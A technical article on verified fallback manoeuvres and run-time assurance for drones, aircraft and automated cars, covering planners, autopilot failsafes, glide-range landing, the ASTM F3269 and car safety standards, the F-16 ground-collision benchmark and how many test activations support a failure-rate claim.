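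The filter ran 400 times a second on a 10-gram microcontroller, taking about 0.35 ms each time. In four further flights, the drone encountered a wall two to four times per flight and never crossed it. Its position estimate, which combined satellite navigation with motion sensors, can be wrong by a metre or two, so the 1.7 m is not a reliable margin in front of a real wall.

### Exploring with a way back

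A drone flying through a forest discovers obstacles as it goes, whereas the walls of a geofence are known in advance. If the drone plans only through space it has already seen, it must fly slowly enough to stop at the edge of that space. Two planners let it fly faster by computing two trajectories each time they plan. The first heads for the goal and may enter unseen space. The second branches off the first and stops inside space that the sensors have shown to be free. As with gatekeeper, the drone commits to the first trajectory up to the branch point, followed by the whole of the second.

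FASTER, a planner from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and SUPER, which a team at the University of Hong Kong presented in *Science Robotics* in 2025, both work like this, but they choose the switch time differently. FASTER sets it before computing the full backup trajectory. It finds the point where the exploring trajectory would enter unseen space, then uses a quick braking estimate to find a late point before it from which the drone could still stop. An optimiser then looks for a full backup trajectory from that point. SUPER optimises the switch time together with the backup trajectory, favouring a late switch.

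A drone flying at 10 m/s that can brake at 10 m/s² needs 5 m to stop. If it sees 20 m of free space ahead, it can fly 15 m, or 1.5 seconds, before it must switch to its backup trajectory. If the free space bends, the drone has to turn as well as brake, and 1.5 seconds may be slightly too late. If so, a planner that has fixed the switch at 1.5 seconds finds no backup trajectory and has to keep its old trajectory. A planner that can move the switch may find a solution at 1.3 seconds and keep its speed. Gatekeeper would also find one by trying 1.5, 1.4 and 1.3 seconds in turn, but it would use a fallback that engineers wrote beforehand instead of a new one.

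SUPER flew at more than 20 m/s through real environments with thin obstacles and narrow gaps, using a lidar, a laser scanner with a longer range than a depth camera. In its developers' tests, its failure rate was 35.9 times lower than that of the planners it was compared with, and it took half the planning time. Part of the speed comes from the hardware, because the drone's thrust is more than five times its weight, which shortens its stopping distance.

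If something moves into the space that was free when the drone last looked, neither planner's guarantee covers it.

### A leader's path as everybody's fallback

The formation flight through engagement zones used the leader's path as the followers' backup set, but left out collisions between the aircraft. Vielmetti, Agrawal and Panagou (2025), in *Multi-Agent gatekeeper*, add them. Each follower tries to hold its place beside the leader. At every round it looks for a moment at which it could leave its place, join the leader's path and follow it from there. It commits to the latest such moment that passes three checks:

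- The whole route avoids the fixed obstacles.
- It stays a minimum distance δ from the committed trajectories of all the other aircraft.
- Where the follower joins the path, it is at least δ + ε from the others. The extra ε allows for bends, where two aircraft can be closer in a straight line than along the path.

All the aircraft fly the same path with the same commands, so once they are spaced out, they stay spaced out. They plan in turn, each in its own time slot, so that two of them don't claim the same gap at once. The method cannot begin unless every aircraft has found a valid committed trajectory.

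The three researchers simulated a leader and two followers in 100 random worlds, each a 100 m cube with 25 pillars. The followers were supposed to fly 3 m behind the leader and 5 m to either side. The two other methods could also vary the followers' speed, and planned 60 times a second.

| Method | Runs without a collision | Average distance from place in formation |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-Agent gatekeeper | 100% | 6.32 m |
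| Model predictive control | 68% | 4.32 m |
| Control barrier function filter | 22% | 7.48 m |

The collision result is clear, though the other two methods could break the separation rule, at a penalty, whenever their optimiser found no solution. The distances are less impressive, because a follower's place is only 5.8 m from the leader, and a follower at the leader's exact position would score better than 6.32 m. The aircraft evidently spent much of their time in single file. In the model, every aircraft flies at the same constant speed, so a follower that falls behind on the path cannot catch up, which may explain most of the error.

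The end of the path is also a problem, because a fixed-wing aircraft needs a loiter circle or a runway there. The proof requires that two aircraft far enough apart along the path never come within δ of each other. A path that crosses itself can break this rule, and so can a loiter circle, because an aircraft one full lap behind another is in the same place. Separate circles at different heights would be one solution.

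In a test with real aircraft, three small quadrotors flew through a narrow gate in single file and formed up again on the other side, five times without a collision. A computer calculated the trajectories beforehand, and a motion-capture system told the drones where they were. The test shows that drones can fly such trajectories, but not that they can agree on them over a radio link with delays. Vielmetti and colleagues assume perfect communication and call the result a proof of concept.

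### What ordinary autopilots do

Most small drones do not keep a verified fallback manoeuvre available. Many run PX4 or ArduPilot, two open-source autopilots that respond to a lost radio link or a low battery with a *failsafe*, a fixed reaction the operator chooses before the flight.

| Response | What the drone does | What the autopilot checks first |
|---|---|---|
| Hold or loiter | A multicopter hovers, and a fixed-wing drone circles at a set radius | Nothing around the hover point or circle |
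| Return | Climbs to a set height, flies straight home, then lands or circles | By default, no obstacles on the way |
| SmartRTL (ArduPilot) | Flies back along its recorded route, with loops cut out | Nothing new, but the route was free on the way out |
| Land | Descends where it is | By default, nothing on the ground below |

The first, second and fourth responses are what this field calls backup controllers, but they run without a check. If the return height is 60 m and a 75 m mast stands between the drone and its home, the drone flies into the mast. The operator has to check once for the whole area, by choosing a return height that clears every obstacle.

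SmartRTL comes closest to a verified fallback because, like the leader's path, its recorded route is one that an aircraft has already flown safely. However, a new obstacle such as a crane may now block the route, the memory for recording it is limited, and a long route home may use more battery than a straight one. ArduPilot can also plan a return around known fences and around obstacles that its sensors detect, if the operator has set this up.

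Both projects have moved towards checking ahead. PX4 can compare the battery's remaining flight time with the time needed to get home, and turn back while there is still enough. This checks whether the drone is still in its recoverable set, with battery as the only constraint. PX4 also has an experimental geofence option that predicts whether the drone could still stop or turn before the fence and acts before the drone crosses it, whereas the usual geofence reacts only afterwards.

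### Keeping a landing site within reach

Every fallback described so far needs a working engine. When a fixed-wing aircraft's engine fails, its loiter circle becomes a descending spiral, and the only lasting safe state is on the ground. The aircraft therefore needs a landing site within gliding range.

If the 25 m/s drone's engine fails 100 m above the ground and it glides 10 m forward for every metre of height it loses, it can reach a field up to 1,000 m ahead in still air. To reach a field directly behind, it must first turn round. At 30° of bank, the turn covers almost 390 m of flight path and uses about 45 m of height, more than straight flight over the same distance because a banked wing needs more lift and so causes more drag. The remaining 55 m of height take the drone to a field no more than 550 m behind the point where the engine failed. With an 8 m/s headwind, it can reach about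 680 m ahead but 850 m behind.

Along a straight route in still air, suitable fields can therefore be up to about 1,550 m apart. At a height of 200 m, they can be 3.6 km apart. Doubling the height more than doubles the distance because the turn uses roughly the same height in both cases. A real planner has to reduce these distances to allow for lining up with the field and for errors in the wind estimate.

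This check is stricter than gatekeeper's because an engine can fail at any time. The drone needs a reachable field at every point of the nominal stretch, so a candidate with a gap in the middle must fail even if it ends above a runway. With gatekeeper, the computer chooses when to switch and can wait until the manoeuvre works, so a car can drive beside a lorry for eight seconds without an immediate fallback.

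In 2006 Ella Atkins and colleagues published a planner for airliners that have lost all thrust. It finds the runways within gliding range, ranks them, and builds a path to the best one from turns and straight glides. Matthew Coombes and colleagues at Loughborough University later worked out which fields an unpowered drone can reach in a steady wind, where a banked turn traces a drifting curve over the ground instead of a circle. Both methods find landing sites after the failure. Running the same calculation for every point of a planned route would show where an aircraft that lost thrust would have no landing site within reach.

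Human pilots have long had to keep a fallback available. US regulations require a single-engine land aircraft carrying charter passengers over water to fly high enough to reach land by gliding, except during take-off and landing. If the engine stops, Smart Glide, a function sold by the aircraft instrument maker Garmin, picks an airport within gliding range and steers towards it, but the pilot still has to land the aircraft.

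Garmin's Autoland covers the opposite case, in which the pilot is incapacitated but the engine still works. It chooses an airport, radios air traffic control and lands. *PC-12 PRO Autoland Gains FAA, EASA Approval* (Ryan, 2026) describes the system in a turboprop, for which American and European regulators approved it in September 2026. Unlike Auto GCAS, it leaves the aircraft on a runway, where an unconscious pilot can stay. More than 2,500 aircraft of over 15 models now carry it, according to *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026), but it has only one recorded emergency use, which succeeded. One success in one attempt rules out very little, because a system that failed half the time would have a 50% chance of the same record.

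## Testing and certifying the fallback system

Hobbs and colleagues call verification and certification the largest barrier to using autonomous control in aircraft and cars. A developer who says that a vehicle always has a safe fallback makes several claims, which a reviewer can check one by one. The reviewer can reasonably begin with the backup set, because the other checks are worth little if the vehicle can leave that set.

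### Does the backup set hold?

The reviewer needs to find where the developer proves that the backup controller keeps the vehicle in the backup set. Published theorems often assume this. For example, the theorem behind the F-16 flights of Singletary and colleagues assumes that the backup set is forward invariant, so the designer has to prove it for each vehicle.

The usual way to prove that the vehicle stays inside the backup set is to check the set's edge. If the backup controller never moves the vehicle outwards from any point on the edge, the vehicle can't leave. Suppose a hovering drone's backup set allows speeds up to 0.1 m/s, and the controller brakes at 2 m/s² for every 1 m/s of speed. At the edge it brakes at 0.2 m/s², so the limit holds as long as gusts accelerate the drone by no more than that. The reviewer should compare this figure with the gusts the operator flies in. The set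 also has to limit the drone's position, not just its speed.

Tests can replace the proof only if they cover the whole boundary of the safe set. Testing a finite number of points is enough if engineers also know how much the result can change between neighbouring points, and the margin at every tested point is at least that large. Ten thousand random simulations in which the vehicle never leaves the set make a large unsafe stretch of boundary unlikely, but they don't rule out a small one.

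### Is there a valid trajectory at the start?

The safety proof needs a valid starting trajectory. In simulations by Mehmood and colleagues, the robots start at rest with an instruction to stay there, and the F-16s start with a stored instruction to fly clockwise circles indefinitely.

Real vehicles often start in less convenient states. A driver may switch on the automated system at 30 m/s, or the computer may restart mid-trip with an empty memory. The software should not follow the nominal plan until one candidate fallback trajectory has passed verification, and until then a driver, a pilot or a separate controller has to steer. The logs should always show a valid committed trajectory before the first nominal command.

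### Does the check finish in time?

The reviewer should compare the longest time a check takes with the length of the control step. For seven robots, Mehmood and colleagues' check took 1.5 to 2 ms of a 300 ms step, which leaves plenty of time.

In the largest simulation, 15 F-16s cross a circle 27 km wide, and the computer chooses a new strategy every two seconds. The laptop simulates one aircraft 55 times faster than real time. If it simulated all 15 in turn, it would cover only about seven seconds of flight in each two-second step, but crossing the circle takes nearly two minutes. Fifteen processors working in parallel would cover 110 seconds. Real aircraft, unlike simulated ones, can't pause while the check runs.

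If a check overruns its time limit, the vehicle keeps the stored trajectory. But if checks overrun often, new candidate trajectories rarely replace it, and the vehicle keeps starting its fallback manoeuvre unnecessarily.

### What happens between the calculated points?

A simulation calculates the vehicle's motion in small time steps, and each step can add an error. Suppose a program calculates the stopping distance of a car braking from 20 m/s at 6 m/s², in steps of 0.1 s. If it updates the position before the speed in each step, the predicted distance is about 1 m too long. Updating the speed first makes it about 1 m too short, so the check may approve a trajectory that ends in a collision. Better integration methods nearly remove this error.

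A check that compares positions only at fixed times can also miss the moment of closest approach. In the simulation with 15 aircraft, the smallest separation was 1,500.5 feet and the required one was 1,500 feet (457 m). If a checker compared positions every 0.1 s, and two aircraft passed each other at a relative speed of 246 m/s, their closest approach could fall 0.05 s from the nearest sample. The true separation could then be about half a foot smaller than the sampled one, just below the limit. Checks over whole time intervals, like those of Pek and colleagues, avoid this problem.

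### What happens when the checker fails?

A checker that crashes or freezes does little harm if a separate controller holds the stored trajectory, as in Pek's design. Mehmood and colleagues also suggest running the untrusted controllers on their own hardware, so that they can't crash the operating system the checker runs on.

A checker that rejects everything is safe but useless, yet it meets Mehmood and colleagues' definition of a correct checker. They therefore prove separately that the planner keeps full control if its commands always leave a way to safety, the backup controller always finds that way, and the checker always accepts it.

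A checker that approves a bad trajectory is dangerous because nothing after it will catch the mistake. Engineers can test for this by feeding it trajectories known to be bad, such as one that ends in a wall or requires harder braking than the tyres allow. They can also stop the checker's process, delay its data and corrupt its memory while the vehicle is moving on a test track.

### What do the two controllers share?

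The reviewer can trace every input of the planner, the checker and the backup controller to its source, and mark any source that more than one of them uses. Suppose a drone's satellite receiver freezes and keeps reporting the same position. If all three components rely on that position, the checker passes every candidate manoeuvre while the drone flies towards the boundary. Comparing the position with the airspeed sensor's reading would expose the fault, because a drone with an airspeed of 25 m/s can't stay in one place in light wind.

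According to *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023), most aircraft have three or four redundant systems that vote to identify a faulty one. This works when one unit breaks, but if all the copies run the same software, they can all make the same mistake, which voting would miss.

### Reading failures from the logs

To investigate a failure, engineers need the vehicle's estimated state, the committed trajectory and its switch time, the result of every check with the reason for any rejection, the computing time, and the command the vehicle carried out.

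| Failure | What the logs show | Likely causes |
|---|---|---|
| Needless intervention | The fallback starts, but a replay of the nominal plan against later sensor data shows no violation | Predictions or margins that are too wide, or a model that is too simple |
| Deadlock | The vehicle stays in its backup set, and every candidate fails for the same reason | Too little margin around the stopping place, or a planner that repeats a blocked route |
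| Rapid switching | Control alternates between planner and fallback many times a minute, and the commands jump | The same condition for leaving and resuming the plan, or noisy measurements |
| Late activation | The first fallback command comes after the committed switch time | Slow checks, delayed sensor data or slow actuators |
| Fallback leaves its predicted path | The check passed, but the measured position moves outside the tube around the trajectory | Wind, poor grip or extra load that the model omits |

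The replay in the first row is approximate, because other drivers would have reacted differently if the car had kept driving. Deadlock is easy to overlook, because a vehicle that stands still for an hour causes no collision and may count as a success.

Reducing a fallback system's unnecessary interventions can make a collision more likely. *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025) describes a simulated jet that dives from 3,500 m. The software waits about eight seconds before it levels the wings and pulls up at nearly the maximum rate, and the jet clears the required height. Intervening this late avoids disturbing the pilot, but a delay in the sensors or controls would use up height that the manoeuvre needs.

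### The aviation standard

The main aviation standard for these systems is F3269, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems*. ASTM, a standards organisation, wrote it mainly for drones and first published it in 2017. ASTM lists the 2021 edition as active.

F3269 uses the term "complex function" for a component that has not gone through the accepted aviation design process, such as a neural network or a cheap commercial autopilot. Four trusted components surround it. An input manager checks the data, a safety monitor watches for unsafe conditions, a recovery function flies the fallback, and a switch selects which commands reach the aircraft. The designer sets bounds that the aircraft must never cross and, inside them, a threshold that triggers the recovery. For the drone that needed 130 m to turn away from the airspace boundary and keep its margin,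 the threshold would be 130 m from the boundary.

The designer also has to work out the system's *coverage*, the set of conditions in which it can protect the aircraft:

$$D_{\text{RTA}} = \Big(\bigcup_i D_{RF_i}\Big) \cap \Big(\bigcup_j D_{M_j}\Big)$$

Here D_RF is the set of conditions in which a given recovery function works, and D_M is the set in which a given monitor can detect trouble. The aircraft may use the system only inside the coverage. Taken literally, the formula covers too much, because it includes conditions where the working monitor can trigger only a recovery function that doesn't work there. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who worked on the new edition of the standard, state the requirement more carefully in their paper *ASTM F3269*, saying that the monitor must be able to trigger a suitable recovery.

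The standard requires designers to quantify every delay from the sensors to the end of the recovery and to detect failures of the trusted components. It only recommends limiting false alarms and rapid switching. The recovery function must keep the aircraft within the bounds, and the designer must show that it does, but the standard doesn't prescribe a proof method.

According to Nagarajan and colleagues, the trusted components must meet the same level of assurance that the autopilot would have needed on its own. If an autopilot failure could be catastrophic, the monitor and the fallback both need the strictest level. The approach therefore saves work only if these components are much simpler than the autopilot.

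### What aviation authorities accept

Following ASTM F3269 doesn't by itself earn an approval. When the 2021 edition was published, there was no accepted formal guidance for certifying commercial drones with complex functions. Authorities normally require evidence from the design stage for each piece of hardware and software. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) points out that the standards for this evidence date from before machine learning matured. In November 2025 the European regulator EASA proposed detailed guidance on trustworthy AI in aviation. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations* calls run-time assurance the most likely near-term route to certifying advanced controllers.

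Approval has been easier to get where the risk is low or a pilot does the ordinary flying. For many drones in Europe, the requirements depend on the risk of each flight. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a feasibility study for a German cargo drone whose monitor ends the flight if the drone leaves its geofence, to keep it from reaching a populated area. Garmin's Autoland, which regulators have approved, takes over from a licensed pilot, so nobody had to argue that an uncertified computer could fly the rest of the time.

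Authorities also fund proofs, as the US Federal Aviation Administration did for *Safe Vertical Maneuvers for Non-deterministic, Accelerating Dynamics* (2017). The team behind it had been independently verifying the collision avoidance system ACAS X since 2013. *Case Study* reports that researchers using a theorem prover found cases where the system's advice to pilots conflicted with their safety theorem. They examined a version still under development, which is the best time to find such conflicts.

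### Safety cases for cars

Car developers address the same question with a safety case, a structured argument that the new UN regulation requires. The case divides a broad claim, such as "the car poses no unreasonable risk", into narrower ones until evidence can settle each of them. One such claim might be that the car comes to an acceptable stop after any single fault in its main computer. The evidence could be a power supply diagram, a thousand tests in which engineers cut the computer's power, and braking distances measured on wet roads.

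ISO 26262, the car industry's functional-safety standard, uses reasoning close to that of F3269. It grades requirements from A up to D by the harm a malfunction could cause. A developer may split a D requirement between a planner built under ordinary quality management and a checker that meets level D, but must show that the two are sufficiently independent. A separate standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, such as a working camera failing to detect a child.

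Developers who follow UL 4600, a 2020 standard for the safety cases of autonomous products, should keep testing their claims after the car is on the road. If a developer claims that the fallback stays within 0.3 m of its predicted path, every larger deviation in the logs is evidence against the claim and should lead the developer to review the safety argument. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) describes a related idea for an aviation system with a neural network, in which software calculates during operation how confident engineers can still be in a safety claim.

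F3269 gives a reviewer a list of required items, whereas a safety case lets the developer choose the argument. That freedom suits unusual vehicles, but it also lets a developer leave out an awkward question, such as how long the car may stand in a traffic lane. For each claim, a reviewer can ask what result would have disproved it and whether anybody looked for that result.

### The F-16 recovery benchmark

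*Verification Challenges in F-16 Ground Collision Avoidance and Other Automated Maneuvers* (Heidlauf, Collins and colleagues, 2018) provides a simulated jet with 16 state variables for testing verification methods. After a short delay, its recovery logic performs the same roll and 5 g pull-up as the F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), but it is unrelated to the code in real F-16s. Some test cases shift the centre of gravity by up to 25% or change the aerodynamic forces and moments by 40% or more.

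*Part-X* (2021) applies a guided search to this model. The search starts the jet in a steep dive at many combinations of roll, pitch and yaw, and concentrates simulations where the boundary between recovery and crash seems to lie. Each search used up to 5,000 simulations, and the researchers repeated it 50 times per starting altitude.

| Starting altitude | Guided searches that found a crash | Random searches that found a crash | Worst clearance found |
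|---|---|---|---|
| 2,300 ft | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 | −38.5 ft |
| 2,338 ft | 35 of 50 | 15 of 50 | −0.4 ft |
| 2,338.2 ft | 23 of 50 | 6 of 50 | −0.2 ft |
| 2,338.4 ft | 4 of 50 | 0 of 50 | −0.04 ft |
| 2,338.5 ft | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | +0.06 ft |
| 2,350 ft | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | +11.6 ft |

The guided search found a crash at 2,338.4 feet that 250,000 random simulations missed, so a tester who relied on random sampling would have declared that altitude safe.

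In the last column, starting 50 feet higher raises the worst clearance by almost exactly 50 feet, so the result at 2,300 feet is enough to put the boundary near 2,338.5 feet. Locating it to a tenth of a foot has little practical use, though, because a small error in the aerodynamic model would probably move it much further.

A crash found in a search for failures doesn't always mean that the recovery logic is poor. *A Bayesian approach to breaking things* (2023) reports that a jet's original recovery logic can't keep it safe over the whole intended range of starting states, and adds a neural network that helps at low altitude. The jet starts at about 1,500 feet (457 m), usually in a dive of around 36° but sometimes in a much steeper one. At the benchmark's usual speed of 165 m/s, an immediate 5 g pull-up from an 81° dive needs about 530 m. No recovery limited to 5 g could save that jet, so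 a fair test would have to exclude such starts.

The F-16 benchmark is still in use in the 2026 ARCH-COMP competition, in which eight search tools took part (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report*, 2026). The jet passes if it stays above the ground for 15 seconds. This doesn't test for a backup set, because a jet that is about to enter a second dive after 15 seconds also passes.

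### A proof and a prediction for one car

In *Safe and Resilient Practical Waypoint-following for Autonomous Vehicles*, Lin, Mitsch and colleagues (2022) combined two kinds of check on a simulated racing car steered by a neural network. For the long term, they used a theorem prover to derive conditions under which the car can still reach its next waypoint at a permitted speed. The prover runs beforehand, so the car only has to evaluate arithmetic. For the short term, a reachability program calculates every position the car could occupy in the next few moments and compares these with the track edges and obstacles.

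On a track where the network drove well, the theorem-based check still raised alarms, either when the car had passed a waypoint and not yet received the next one or when it was gently correcting its course. The reachability check raised none. If the fallback had responded to the theorem-based check alone, it would have repeatedly interrupted harmless driving. Lin and colleagues therefore start the fallback only when the reachability check fails.

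The network drove off the road on two tracks with bends unlike those in its training data, but the combined system kept the car on the road. The combined system also got the car past three moving obstacles without a collision.

Together, the theorem and the reachability check give a weaker guarantee than they appear to. The theorem assumes a simplified car whose wheels don't slip, and it ignores the track edges. The reachability check uses a more detailed steering model but covers only a short time. If the theorem's conditions fail but the reachability check passes, the car keeps driving with no lasting guarantee. The fallback then steers towards a safe state that the computer found by sampling. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that sampling isn't guaranteed to find such a state, and they leave to future work whether the fallback's optimiser will always have a solution.

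### How many activations are enough?

Suppose a carmaker states that its fallback fails in no more than one activation in 1,000. The formula that Bastani and colleagues use for random simulations gives the number n of activations without a failure that would support this claim with 95% confidence:

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.999} \approx 2{,}995$$

If one of the activations fails, the number rises to about 4,740.

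If each car needs its fallback once in 10,000 hours, observing 2,995 activations takes about 30 million hours of driving. A fleet of 1,000 cars, each driving 15 hours a day, would take about five and a half years to drive that long. If the fallback activated every 100 hours, the same fleet would take about three weeks. A better planner therefore makes it slower to show that the fallback works, because the fallback activates less often.

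By the same formula, the 14 test points that Singletary and colleagues flew support only the claim that the failure rate is below about 19%, even if all of them count as successes. The 1,670 automatic pull-ups in the Auto GCAS tests support a rate below about one in 560, but only for conditions like those in the tests, where the crews were alert and had planned each dive.

Developers can collect fallback activations faster by triggering them on purpose. On a test track they can collect hundreds a day, but these tests omit the conditions that would trigger a real activation, such as a failing sensor or sudden downpour, unless engineers recreate them. Simulation can produce millions of activations, but it can't reveal an error in the vehicle model if the simulator and the checker use the same model.

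Strictly, the test count restarts whenever the software changes, so a carmaker that updates everything monthly would never finish testing. It could update only the planner and leave the checker and the fallback unchanged, but a new planner may lead the car into situations where the fallback has never had to take over.
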